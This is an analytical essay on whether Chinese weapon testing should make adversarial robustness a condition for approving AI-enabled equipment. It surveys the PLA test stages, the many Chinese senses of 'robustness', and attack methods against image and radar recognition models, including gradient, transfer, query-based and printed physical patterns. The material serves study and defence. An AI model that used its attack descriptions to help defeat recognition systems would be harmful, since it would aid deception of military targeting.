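# Adversarial robustness as a qualification criterion in Chinese weapon test and evaluation writing

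## How China tests and approves weapons, and how attacks mislead learned models

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone chooses inputs to mislead it. The subject developed in civilian research on image recognition, but it now concerns militaries too because they are putting learned software into equipment that recognises targets, combines sensor readings and steers uncrewed vehicles. Chinese writers call such systems intelligent equipment (智能化装备), and some Chinese engineers and test specialists ask whether it should have to withstand deliberately misleading inputs before the People's Liberation Army (PLA) approves it. They have published many ways of measuring robustness, but no official Chinese pass mark, the score a weapon would have to reach, has come to light.

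The discussion draws on two trades that rarely share a vocabulary: weapons testing, and the computer science of attacks on models.

### The approval sequence

Chinese test and evaluation (试验鉴定) has three stages. The performance test (性能试验) checks equipment against its technical specifications. The operational test (作战试验) checks whether the equipment can do its mission in near-combat conditions. In-service assessment (在役考核) takes place after units receive it. Automatic target recognition, for example, is software that detects and classifies targets in radar, infrared or optical data. For a reconnaissance drone that uses it, a performance test might measure how many vehicles the drone classifies correctly at a stated range. An operational test would set the drone against an opponent who jams, hides and moves. In-service assessment would show how well it works after a year of bad weather and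 lens wear, with ordinary crews operating it.

Each stage informs a different decision. In the usual Chinese terminology, the performance test leads to a state appraisal (状态鉴定), a judgement that the design meets its specifications, and the operational test leads to approval for fielding (列装定型). In-service assessment comes too late to prevent fielding, so its findings inform repairs, upgrades and the next design.

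Each stage has its own textbook from the National Defense Industry Press. *航空火控系统试飞综合评估技术与方法探讨* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on flight-testing aircraft fire-control systems, cites the volumes on operational testing (2012), in-service assessment (2020) and performance testing (2022).

The 2012 textbook is also the source of the definition of an operational test used in *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* (Wang, 2019), a survey of how foreign forces test electronic warfare equipment. Under this definition, testers place equipment in an environment close to real combat, with an opponent, and assess how effective and suitable it is as it carries out its mission. Wang, an assistant researcher at PLA Unit 91776 in Beijing, cares about the opponent because electronic warfare equipment exists to fight other equipment, so only a realistic contest can show its worth.

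The Chinese word for "with an opponent" here, 对抗 (*duikang*), can confuse readers because Chinese computer scientists also use it for "adversarial" in "adversarial example" (对抗样本). A military author who calls for trials in a *duikang* environment may well mean jammers and opposing troops rather than altered inputs. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a PLA Daily commentary, Zhang (2026) warns that even the most advanced weapon will hardly become combat power if it stays in the laboratory and on the display stand without a trial in such an environment. Zhang proposes realistic training as the remedy but sets no condition for approving a weapon.

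Parts of the sequence are still quite new. *美军航天装备作战试验鉴定策略研究及案例分析*, a study of how the US military tests space equipment, describes operational testing as a newly required and very difficult step for China's own space equipment. *地空导弹武器装备环境适应性试验 现状与未来发展*, a paper on surface-to-air missiles, notes that weapons already in use coped badly with their surroundings. It attributes this partly to faults in the methods, sample sizes and choice of terrain in earlier tests, and describes how the reform of test and evaluation spreads environmental testing over a weapon's whole life.

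Troops find problems of this kind with uncrewed systems as well. *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, a commentary by India's Takshashila Institution on an April 2026 PLA Daily report, describes a deputy brigade commander of the 82nd Group Army who operates uncrewed mine-clearing equipment and stays late to work out how crewed and uncrewed machines can act together. It is unclear whether the PLA would count this as formal in-service assessment, but problems like this appear only once a unit has the machine.

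### Who sets the rules and who decides

The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA and sets the rules for testing and evaluating its equipment. In February 2022 Xi signed an order introducing a regulation on this work (军队装备试验鉴定规定). Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, translates its title as "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment". The state news agency Xinhua issued a short summary, which appears in CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022). The regulation has 56 articles in 11 chapters, took effect on 10 February, and sets out the basic tasks, contents and management mechanisms of test and evaluation. The English summary does not include the stages of testing, the offices responsible for them or any scores, and it does not show whether the regulation treats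 learned software differently from mechanical parts.

*China’s military ‘gets final say on weapons’ with new combat-readiness rules*, Chan's article in the South China Morning Post, reports one outside view that the regulation shifted power towards the user. Zhou Chenming, a researcher at the Yuan Wang military science and technology think tank in Beijing, told the newspaper that the main purpose was to let the PLA make the final decision, since it will use the weapons, and take the initiative in testing them. This is an analyst's interpretation, though it fits what test specialists had been asking for. In 2019 Wang described China as being at a critical point in its test reform and urged the authorities to define the responsibilities of the departments that manage testing and the forces that carry out each stage. Wang's model was the United States, where operational testers are independent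 of the developers, the buyers and the eventual users. The open summary of the 2022 regulation does not show how far China has adopted that model.

The commission's Equipment Development Department emerged from the military reform that dissolved the old General Armaments Department in November 2015 and set up centralised structures for test and evaluation. In an interview published by China Military Online (2019) on 1 October 2019, Wang Changqin said the new department was a way to strengthen unified leadership over equipment, and spoke of building a test and evaluation system to ensure that equipment suits real combat. An online encyclopedia entry, *Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission*, lists a bureau for test evaluation among the department's offices as of 2018. These sources show that oversight is central, but not which office approves each stage.

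The department also helps produce military standards. Its contract supervision bureau proposed one on acceptance, *装备检验验收要求* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), which sets out how military representatives inspect equipment that the PLA has ordered or sent for repair. Acceptance differs from approval because it checks deliveries rather than the design, which the test sequence judges. With software, a weakness in an approved model is present in every faithful copy, so an inspector who compares the copies with the contract could pass them all.

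Other regulations cover the work before and after testing. The procurement rules of November 2021 have 42 articles. They put the Central Military Commission in charge of overall administration while the theatre commands concentrate on combat, according to Global Times' *New regulations to provide PLA with rapid, combat-oriented equipment deliveries*. Revised rules on equipment research followed on 1 March 2025. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) lists quality control, cost management and acceptance procedures among their subjects.

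### Who writes about testing, and what stays secret

Much of the open literature comes from people who run tests, and they often publish under their unit's number. Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024) of PLA Unit 63966, for example, published *信息化战争条件下的数字化装备试验发展* in the journal 国防科技 (National Defense Technology). They built digital models of a piece of equipment and the terrain around it, used them to design and evaluate an operational test, and found the digital test quicker and cheaper than one with real equipment.

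Industry institutes write about testing from the builder's side. *Exploration and Application of Armaments Test Standard Information Management Mode*, by Shi, Yu and colleagues at the Marine Design and Research Institute of China in Shanghai, deals with the increasingly complicated set of standards for performance qualification tests. Civilian universities sometimes write jointly with a test range. *基于重要度的改进型装备可靠性鉴定试验优化方法* (Dui, Chen and Chen, 2016), from Zhengzhou University and the China Ordnance Test Center, covers how to choose which parts of an improved tank to put through reliability testing. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, produces work closer to machine learning, such as a 2016 dissertation on recognising targets in radar images that Song and colleagues cite.

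The paper appeared in Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica. Its reference list is a guide to where else the field publishes, including Acta Armamentarii, Systems Engineering and Electronics, Journal of Ordnance Equipment Engineering, Fire Control & Command Control, Aero Weaponry and the Journal of Radars.

These journals show only part of what testers do. Chinese funding rules separate secret from open work from the start. Under *“十三五”装备预研共用技术和领域基金项目立项评审工作规范* (2017), which governs reviews of early-stage equipment research, an institution needs a secrecy credential to apply for a classified topic but not for an open one. Reviewers may not publish classified content in any form. Researchers can also win recognition without publishing. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *国防科学技术奖励办法* (2010) extends the state's defence invention award to inventions in dual-use technology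 that are kept from the public for secrecy reasons.

Even military organisations have trouble sharing data with each other. *某型装备试验数据交换共享标准化实践* (2023), by Ye, Fu and colleagues, most of them at PLA Unit 95910, describes a type of equipment for which a large amount of test data had accumulated. Users could not easily exchange the data because nobody had settled what they could share, how to code it or how their systems should connect.

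An open paper is good evidence of how its authors think a test should work and of what they measured on the data they had, but weaker evidence of what the PLA requires. The lack of a published pass mark could mean that the mark is classified, that it is negotiated separately for each weapon, or that none exists.

### What an adversarial example is

The clearest Chinese account of the attacks comes from civilian computer science. *深度学习的对抗攻击与鲁棒性测评* (Dong, 2021), a doctoral dissertation at Tsinghua University, opens with a photograph of the Alps that a model labels correctly with 94.39 percent confidence. Adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice makes the model label the picture a dog with 99.99 percent confidence. The same method makes it label a pufferfish a crab. Dong's explanation is that deep networks learn statistical regularities in their data but not what makes an object what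 it is, and that someone who knows those regularities can exploit them.

The formal definition is short. Let *C* be a classifier, *x* an input and *y* its true class. An altered input *x\** is an adversarial example if

*C*(*x\**) ≠ *y*  and  *D*(*x\**, *x*) ≤ *ε*,

where *D* measures the distance between the two inputs and *ε* is the largest change the attacker may make. Without the limit the definition would be empty, since anybody can fool a classifier by replacing a picture of a tank with a picture of a dog. (How large *ε* should be in a weapon test is a separate dispute.) Attackers may also differ in what they want. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, for instance making a tank register as a bus. The targeted attack is harder, and whenever it succeeds the untargeted goal has been met as well.

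### Why tiny changes add up

A toy classifier shows where the effect comes from. Suppose it reads 1,000 numbers, such as pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant *b*:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀ + *b*.

The classifier outputs "vehicle" if the score *s* is above zero and "background" if it is below. Each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. One image of a vehicle scores 1.5, so the classifier is right by a margin of 1.5.

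Now an attacker shifts every input by 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale of 255 grey levels. Where the weight is positive the attacker lowers the input, and where it is negative the attacker raises it. Each shift then takes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 off the score. That is nothing much by itself, but there are 1,000 of them and they all push the same way:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2.0.

The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5, and the vehicle becomes background.

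Random noise of the same size does far less. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, most of the shifts cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.002 × √1,000, or 0.06. Overturning the margin of 1.5 would take a random movement about 24 times the typical one. A tester who adds only random noise will therefore find this classifier almost perfectly steady and miss its weakness to a deliberate attack. Chinese test writing also uses "robustness" to mean several other things, including resistance to noise. The gap between attack and noise widens with the number of inputs, because the attacker's effect grows in proportion to that number and the effect of noise grows only with its square root, so the gap is especially large for sensor images, which have a great many inputs.

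Deep networks are not linear overall, but near any one input they often behave roughly like linear models. The gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to a small change in each input value, then plays the role of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Dong credits to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step in the direction that increases the model's error. Later methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Even with small changes to the input, they come close to a 100 percent attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the attack produces the intended error) against models with ordinary training.

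### What the attacker knows

The toy example is a white-box attack, one made with full knowledge of the model, because the attacker knew the sign of every weight. Dong distinguishes three types of black-box attack, in which the attacker has no access to the model's internals.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples against it, and hopes they also fool the real target. If a substitute for the toy classifier gives the attacker the correct sign for 800 of the 1,000 weights, those 800 shifts lower the score by 1.6 and the 200 mistaken ones raise it by 0.4. The net fall of 1.2 leaves the classifier correct with 0.3 to spare. The attacker needs more than 875 correct signs to cause an error. The same classifier, facing changes of the same size, therefore fails the white-box test and passes this black-box one. This is why a robustness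 result means little without a statement of what the attacker knew.

A score attack queries a model that returns its confidence in each class, so it needs no substitute model. An attacker could recover all the signs in the toy classifier in about a thousand queries by slightly changing one input at a time and watching the score. A decision attack sees only the final label and usually takes many more queries. Dong devised a version for face recognition that needs fewer queries, compared attacks at limits of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, and used the method to fool a commercial face-verification service run by Tencent.

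These attacks assume that the attacker can feed numbers directly into the model. An opponent in the field normally has to alter a physical object instead, and the alteration has to work when a sensor records the object at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Dong reviews several experiments in which researchers achieved this. Athalye and colleagues included the expected variations in their calculation and 3D-printed objects that a model misclassified from camera images. Sharif and colleagues designed a pattern that allowed for a printer's colour errors and put it on a pair of glasses, whose wearer could fool a face recognition system.

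## What Chinese test writing means by robustness

Chinese engineers usually write "robustness" as 鲁棒性 (*lubangxing*), whose first two characters imitate the sound of the English word "robust". They use the term for several properties, and a weapon can have one without the others. It can describe a network of weapons that can still fight after losing a radar, a drone swarm that keeps watching an area after some drones crash, or an image classifier that gives the right answer despite deliberately altered pixels.

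*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish between different meanings of robustness. The researchers reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners to determine what a robustness audit should cover. They define a robust system as one that keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Under their requirements, a robustness claim must specify the behaviour, the change and an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum accuracy. They warn that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under others. They wrote the requirements for civilian software and have not yet tried them in real audits, but the distinctions can be applied to weapons fairly easily.

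Chinese writing on military and uncrewed systems yields at least six such properties:

| Property | What changes | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of a weapon network | Sensors, command posts, weapons or links drop out | The network's ability to complete engagements |
| Stability of a drone swarm | Drones fail, or an enemy destroys them | The swarm's joint performance, such as the area it observes |
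| Stability of a learned policy | The environment differs from the one used in training | Results such as reward and number of collisions |
| Tolerance of natural noise | Weather, light, blur or sensor wear alters the inputs | Accuracy |
| Resistance to jamming | An opponent transmits energy that hides or corrupts signals | Detection, communication or navigation |
| Adversarial robustness | Someone chooses inputs to mislead the model | Correct outputs |

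### Networks that lose parts

In *Robustness assessment method for armament system of systems* (2017), Si, Wang and colleagues, most of them at the PLA's National Defense University, treat the robustness of a system of systems (体系) as essentially a question of effectiveness. A system of systems is a set of sensors, command posts and weapons that fight together. They draw the exchanges between these parts as a network, pick out the loops through which an engagement runs, and reduce the network to a set of engagement structures. Then they measure the flows and how effective the structures are. They demonstrate the method on a simulated force for time-critical strikes, which hit targets that are exposed only briefly.

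Chinese test writing uses more elaborate measures of robustness, but a simple count shows the idea. Suppose a force has three sensors, two command posts and four launchers. Every sensor can send data to either command post, and either command post can direct every launcher. There are then 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 ways to get from detecting a target to hitting it. Losing a launcher leaves 18, while losing a command post leaves only 12, so the command posts are the weak point.

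An acceptance board would learn from such a score how well a whole force withstands damage. Si and colleagues liken the analysis to methods for planning which equipment to buy. The score would be much less useful for judging the learned software inside one sensor. In the count above, a sensor whose software mistakes tanks for buses is still present and passing on reports, so all 24 routes survive.

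Related terms add to the confusion, especially for anyone who reads only English titles. Wang, Wu and Wei (2017), in *Weapon system of systems invulnerability analysis based on super network model*, simulate attacks on a weapon network under different "attack strategies" to see how well it holds up. One of their measures is natural connectivity, which rises with the number of alternative closed routes through the network. Their Chinese word for invulnerability is 抗毁性, roughly the ability to withstand destruction. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2019) use the same word in a Chinese title, but the journal's English version has "structural robustness". Resilience (弹性) is a separate term, which Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *武器装备体系弹性技术研究综述*, define as the ability to respond to defects and damage and recover from them.

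### Swarms that lose drones

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent evaluation of the robustness of unmanned swarms in cooperative sensing scenario*, move from the whole force to a single swarm whose drones observe an area together. The authors, from Northwestern Polytechnical University, model cooperation between the drones as a Hawk-Dove game, in which each player either presses its own advantage or gives way. They then make some of the drones fail and combine measurements of the swarm, its environment and its mission results into a robustness index. Four of their data samples show how it behaves:

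| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of drones | 100 | 120 | 90 | 120 |
| Network layout | Community | Regular | Random | Random |
| Which drones fail | None | Random ones | Those playing "strategy A" | The best-connected ones |
| Share that fail | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Sensed-area ratio | 1 | 0.905 | 0.809 | 0.742 |
| Robustness index | 0.657 | 0.495 | 0.58 | 0.524 |

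The sensed-area ratio is easy to interpret. The swarm that lost the best-connected 30 percent of its drones still covered about three quarters of the area. The index is harder to interpret because sample 2 has the lowest score, even though it lost the fewest drones of the three damaged swarms and kept the most coverage. Even the undamaged swarm scores only 0.657. The swarms also differ in size and layout, and the drones in sample 3 have a longer sensing range, so the index evidently reflects more than how much coverage survived. A board would have to know what an index of 0.5 means for the mission before it could make that score a condition of acceptance.

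Shen and colleagues also trained a model to predict the index, and 93 percent of its predictions fell within an error tolerance of 0.04. This figure measures how accurately the model predicts the index, not how robust any swarm is. They present the method as a source of feedback for swarm designers.

Disabling the best-connected drones is a hostile and intelligent act, but it removes drones from the swarm without changing the survivors' inputs. If every drone ran the same recognition software and the same painted pattern fooled all of them, the swarm would lose no drones and no coverage. An earlier method, *Robustness evaluation method for unmanned aerial vehicle swarms*, likewise treats attacks and equipment faults together as disturbances to the swarm. The field also has not settled what to measure. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) reviewed how engineers test swarms and found unclear indicators,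 vague standards and outdated methods.

### Policies that meet a new environment

A policy is the rule a learned agent uses to pick its next action. In *Adaptive Fusion-Based Robustness Evaluation Method for Multi-Agent Game Strategies*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) study policies for several agents that cooperate or compete in a simulator, and examine how much the results fluctuate when the environment's settings change. They object that earlier work often tracks only average reward and leaves out signs of danger such as collisions. Different studies also use different settings, which makes their results hard to compare.

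Li and colleagues base their score on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a set of results divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean removes the units, so the score can combine rewards and collisions. They use a conditional version and weight the measurements partly by expert judgement and partly by how consistently the measurements rank the policies.

The ordinary coefficient of variation measures how stable a policy's performance is, but not how good it is. Suppose a policy earns 60, 80 and 100 points in three environments. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation about 16, so the coefficient is about 0.2. A second policy that earns 40 points everywhere has a coefficient of zero, meaning perfect stability, even though it does worse in all three environments. A board would therefore want to see the level of performance as well as the stability score. With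 both, it could judge whether results from one test setting are likely to hold in another, which is a concern when much of the testing happens in simulation.

Some of these games have opponents, so the Chinese text again uses 对抗, the word for "adversarial". But the opponents are part of the game, and the score measures the effect of changing the environment. It does not test a policy against an opponent who studies it in order to break it. In *Toward evaluating robustness of reinforcement learning* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite, Zheng, Ma and colleagues trained such attackers without giving them access to the policy's internals. Across four tasks, the attackers cut performance by 34 to 54 percent, even though the agents already had a leading form of robustness training. In a game between two agents, the attackers succeeded 83.91 percent of the time. The two teams tested different policies,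 so these results do not show that the policies Li and colleagues scored highly would collapse, but they do show why a board could not infer resistance to such attackers from robustness to a changed environment.

### Noise, jamming and attacks on models

To measure tolerance of natural noise, a tester chooses a type and severity of disturbance, applies it without tailoring it to the model, and counts the correct answers. To measure resistance to jamming, the tester sets the power and frequencies of the interference and records a measure such as the range at which a radar still detects its target. Only the jamming comes from an enemy, but authors often discuss the two together. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how electromagnetic interference, conflicting data from different types of sensors, and changes in weather and terrain combine to weaken a drone swarm's robustness.

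A single system can also involve both jamming and adversarial attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attack the learned software that a jammer uses to decide how to jam, so that it makes bad decisions. An engineer could test the jammer's radio hardware thoroughly without finding this weakness.

Other authors use the plain word 鲁棒性 for resistance to adversarial examples, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do when reviewing attacks on learned policies in *A Survey of Attack, Defense and Related Security Analysis*. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a more specific term, 对抗鲁棒 ("adversarially robust"), in the Chinese title of *Toward trustworthy policy optimization for autonomous driving*. Even this term can be misread on a test range, because 对抗 has a double meaning.

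### Smoke, decoys and printed patterns

It is hard to say where adversarial robustness begins, because armies were deceiving each other's sensors long before neural networks existed. Owotogbe and colleagues define it as robustness against deliberate attempts to make a system behave wrongly, such as by manipulating its inputs. Deliberately laid smoke, dummy tanks and broadband jamming all fit this definition. It is too broad for a weapon test, since a developer could then satisfy an adversarial requirement with a smoke trial.

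A narrower criterion counts an input as adversarial only if someone chose it by searching for the model's errors. This excludes smoke, which hides a tank from anyone looking at the same wavelengths and can be laid by soldiers who don't know that a model exists. It also excludes a dummy tank, which fools both software and people because it looks like a tank, and broadband jamming, which floods a range of frequencies regardless of the software behind the receiver.

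A printed pattern is an adversarial attack if its designer tested many versions against a recognition model and kept the one that was most effective at making it miss the tank, even though a person looking at the picture still sees a tank. The criterion is how the design was chosen, so the same object can fall on either side of it. Troops who scatter radar reflectors, which are pieces of metal that return a strong echo, by rule of thumb are using an ordinary decoy. The same reflectors become an adversarial attack if an engineer runs thousands of layouts through a recognition model and picks the one that causes the most recognition errors.

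One way to check a doubtful case is to imagine replacing the model with another of equal accuracy. The smoke would work about as well as before, but the pattern might not, since attacks do not always transfer between models.

The criterion still has problems. Searching is a matter of degree, so a crew that tries 20 smoke mixtures on a captured drone and keeps the best is also searching for the model's errors, just very slowly. Taken literally, the criterion also leaves out transfer attacks, in which the attacker searches for the errors of a substitute model. Adding "or of a model that stands in for it" would fix this omission.

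Origin is a more awkward problem. A unit might copy a pattern that worked last year without knowing why it worked, or buy ordinary camouflage that happens to hit a weak spot. The model receives the same image either way and makes the same mistake, but the criterion counts the searched-for pattern and leaves out the lucky one. The opposite also happens. A tester who hunts for the combination of fog and sun angle that the model handles worst is searching for its errors, although no enemy made the fog. (An enemy might still choose to attack on a foggy morning.)

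"The model's own errors" are also hard to identify with radar. A person can usually tell what a photograph originally showed and whether it still shows it, but few people could do that with raw radar data. An optimised layout of reflectors may work partly by burying the tank's echo, which would defeat any software, and partly by exploiting quirks of the particular model. A tester could separate the two effects by trying random layouts with the same number of reflectors. If accuracy is 90 percent without reflectors, 70 percent with random layouts and 20 percent with the optimised one, clutter accounts for 20 percentage points of the loss and optimising the layout accounts for the other 50.

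For test purposes, it seems better to apply the criterion to the tester's procedure than to the smoke or the metal. A test contains an adversarial search if the tester can observe how the model, or a stand-in for it, responds and adjust the input accordingly, but not if the tester fixes all the disturbances beforehand without reference to any model. Anyone with a full test report can check which procedure the tester used, even if nobody can tell how a future enemy would arrive at a given pattern.

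### What "robust" alone allows

Suppose a contract requires recognition software for a drone swarm to be "robust" but doesn't define the term. The developer adds random noise to the test images, blurs some of them and switches off a tenth of the drones. The software keeps its accuracy and the swarm keeps its coverage. Because each trial matches an established use of "robust", the developer can honestly report that the product meets the requirement, even though nobody has tested it by attacking the model.

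The toy classifier described earlier would easily pass such a test, because random noise barely changes its score. Yet deliberate shifts of the same size change its answer.

Running more random trials does not show that a system can withstand an adversary. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a large number of scenarios at random, to check a learned collision-avoidance system for drones against an airworthiness standard. Random draws make sense there because other aircraft are not normally trying to cause a crash, but in combat an opponent is. If one scenario in a million makes the system fail, 10,000 random runs have only about a 1 percent chance of including it. An attacker who can observe the system's behaviour and adjust can search for that scenario deliberately.

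Even a precise requirement can leave out adversarial attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to keep a stated minimum accuracy under random Gaussian noise of a stated severity. That claim is complete and has an acceptance criterion, so a board could enforce it, but it involves no attack. A board that wants adversarial robustness has to write the attack into the requirement, including what the tester may alter and what the tester may learn about the model. It would also need separate clauses for jamming, bad weather and lost drones, because a model that withstands the attack may still fail in fog.

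## The argument for making adversarial robustness a condition of approval

Chinese authors have published the parts of a case for such a requirement in separate papers, though none appears to have put them all together. Assembled, the argument runs as follows:

1. Learned software decides whether some weapons work.
2. High accuracy on ordinary data does not show how that software behaves against an opponent.
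3. Opponents can mount attacks that exploit the difference.
4. Existing tests do not cover those attacks.
5. Approval should therefore require a separate test.

The last line is a recommendation, so it depends on a judgement that the test is worth its cost as well as on the facts above it. Chinese engineers have written far more about the weaknesses of models than about what an approval board should do about them.

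### How much depends on the software

In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (2022), Chen, of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, tries to follow the effects of a fooled model through a whole military operation. Chen starts from the kill chain, the sequence of steps from looking for a target to checking the damage. In the American version that Chen uses, the time it takes is a simple sum:

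total time = find + fix + track + target + engage + assess.

Machine-learning software shortens the kill chain by sorting data faster than people can. In Chen's analysis, adversarial examples lengthen four of the steps: find, fix, target and assess. Tracking makes little use of AI, but the sensors that follow a disguised target keep recording the disguise and pass that data to software that uses AI.

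Chen then played the same mission twice in the wargame *Command: Modern Operations*. The Blue side sent a reconnaissance drone to find a target at a Red airfield, and F-35 fighters to bomb it. In the second game, the target carried an adversarial pattern.

| | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
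| Ammunition lost | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of the mission | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |
| Result for Blue | Success | Failure |

With the pattern in place, the drone had to come within about three nautical miles before it recognised the target, and Red's air defences shot it down.

Chen represented the adversarial pattern without attacking any model, by lowering a number that sets how easily Blue can identify the target, from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The table therefore shows what might happen in the game if recognition got that much worse, but not whether a pattern could cause this. Thick fog, entered as the same number, would have had the same effect. Chen also gives only one set of figures for each version, so readers cannot tell how much of the result was luck.

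Later authors state the importance of software more strongly but do even less to measure that importance. *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls software the "soul" of modern weapons and hardware more of a carrier for it. The paper is about maintenance and does not discuss adversarial examples. Major General Sun Bolin (2026), a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, writes that AI is speeding up the development of new kinds of combat forces.

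In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models*, a review led by the National University of Defense Technology, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that human analysts can no longer keep up with the pictures from satellites and drones. They expect many recognition models to run on the aircraft or satellite itself, partly because limited bandwidth and enemy jamming restrict what it can send home. The onboard software would also select which data are of interest, so a person might never see a picture it wrongly passed over.

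The software's mistakes can still do harm when people or other sensors catch them. In Chen's wargame, the Blue commander knew from other intelligence that a target was there and sent the drone closer despite what the software reported, which is how Blue lost the drone. Checking also uses up the time that the software should save. Relying on such checks is more reasonable for an analyst studying satellite pictures at a desk than for a missile in its last seconds of flight, so a rule on approval would have to specify which equipment it covers.

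### High scores and worst cases

Sun and colleagues report that ordinary deep networks perform very well on standard tests but have low worst-case accuracy under most assumptions about the attacker. Worst-case accuracy is the probability that a model still gives the right answer after an attacker makes the most harmful change the rules allow.

They explain how both can be true of the same model by counting its possible inputs. One widely used network takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour channels and eight bits per channel. The number of different pictures it could receive is

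2^(224 × 224 × 3 × 8) = 2^1,204,224.

Any set of training pictures covers almost none of this space. Testers usually draw their test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, so a high score shows that the model works on pictures of that kind, but an opponent can choose pictures from the rest of the space. In one of the team's experiments, changing a single pixel in each image cut an optical model's accuracy from 92.36 to 30.98 percent.

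Other engineers report the same weakness. Shen, Chen and Zhong, in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, say that models for recognising targets from radar profiles are not robust enough. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性*, describe a "robustness gap" between how robust neural networks are and how robust they need to be for engineering use, though their examples are factories, power grids and self-driving cars.

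Accuracy on unaltered pictures doesn't measure resistance to attack. Two models might both score 95 percent on such pictures, then 60 and 20 percent under the same attack, and a buyer who saw only the 95 percent figure could not tell them apart. A sceptic can fairly question how much weight the worst case deserves, since some input will defeat almost any classifier and most such inputs will never appear in front of a sensor. Nobody rejects a tank because a shell exists that can pierce its armour. How much the difference between the two models matters depends on whether anybody can carry out the attack in a war.

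### Whether an opponent could do it

The PLA evidently thinks that fooling an enemy's AI is practical. A November 2025 Defense One article, *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, describes Chinese military writing and training on "counter-AI warfare". A PLA Daily series divides the enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once. The methods include coatings and emitters that make one vehicle resemble another, inputs designed around a model's weak spots, and electromagnetic noise that ties up processors. The PLA therefore has good reason to expect similar attacks on its own AI. Chinese radar specialists Gao, Zhang and colleagues already warn, in *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (2023), that attackers can covertly mislead models that recognise targets in radar images.

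Planning an attack is easier than carrying it out, though, and an opponent may have simpler options. Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training base in the Gobi Desert, in which the Red commander set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The deception fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Blue gave away its own positions by firing and lost more than half of its fire units. Red apparently deceived Blue without computing an adversarial pattern against any particular model.

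Sun and colleagues, by contrast, say that specially designed patterns on a target are cheaper and more flexible to use than traditional electromagnetic stealth. But they give no prices, and stealth is an expensive baseline. An inflatable decoy gun may well be cheaper than both the patterns and stealth.

A better reply is that designing a pattern takes specialists and computers, but each later printed copy may cost little more than ordinary camouflage. Decoys should also become less useful as software gets better at rejecting them, which would make it more worthwhile to attack the software itself. Defense One mentions a 2024 Chinese study on teaching underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys. These points are a reason to expect optimised attacks at some point, but not evidence that they are the best value today.

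Getting access to the model is another obstacle for an attacker. DARPA, the American defence research agency, notes in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. A wartime opponent would rarely have either advantage. An attack built for one version of a model might also fail against a later version. According to the 2025 paper on software support, Russian developers used battlefield data to raise the Lancet drone's accuracy at recognising armoured vehicles from 65 to 89 percent.

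Sun and colleagues answer that many attacks, including transfer attacks, need no inside knowledge. They accept that attackers can seldom reach the training data in sensitive fields, and conclude that altering inputs during use is therefore the greater threat. *针对图像分类的鲁棒物理域对抗伪装* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2024) offers some experimental support for the claim that attacks can work without inside knowledge. It reports making a commercial classifier give a chosen wrong answer 42 percent of the time without access to its internals, and also reports success with 3D-printed models. An opponent might also gain inside knowledge by recovering a crashed drone with the software still on board.

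Several sensors together are harder to fool. Sun and colleagues point out that most existing attacks target optical sensors, so a disguise that fools those sensors could easily be detected in another band. They fooled an optical and a radar model together, but did so by editing the images digitally. Lack of access and multiple sensors make an attack harder and less reliable, but not impossible. None of these experiments involved a fielded weapon, so they don't show how often an attack would work against one.

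### What existing trials leave out

Chinese test specialists often complain that trials are incomplete. The paper on software support attributes this to limits on space, money and safety, which make it hard for live tests to cover extreme conditions. As a result, some software defects appear only in combat. *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法* (2025), a paper on choosing indicators for operational tests, finds that some of these tests amount to performance tests in an extreme environment. If so, they repeat an earlier stage of testing under harsher conditions instead of examining the weapon's mission in combat, as they should.

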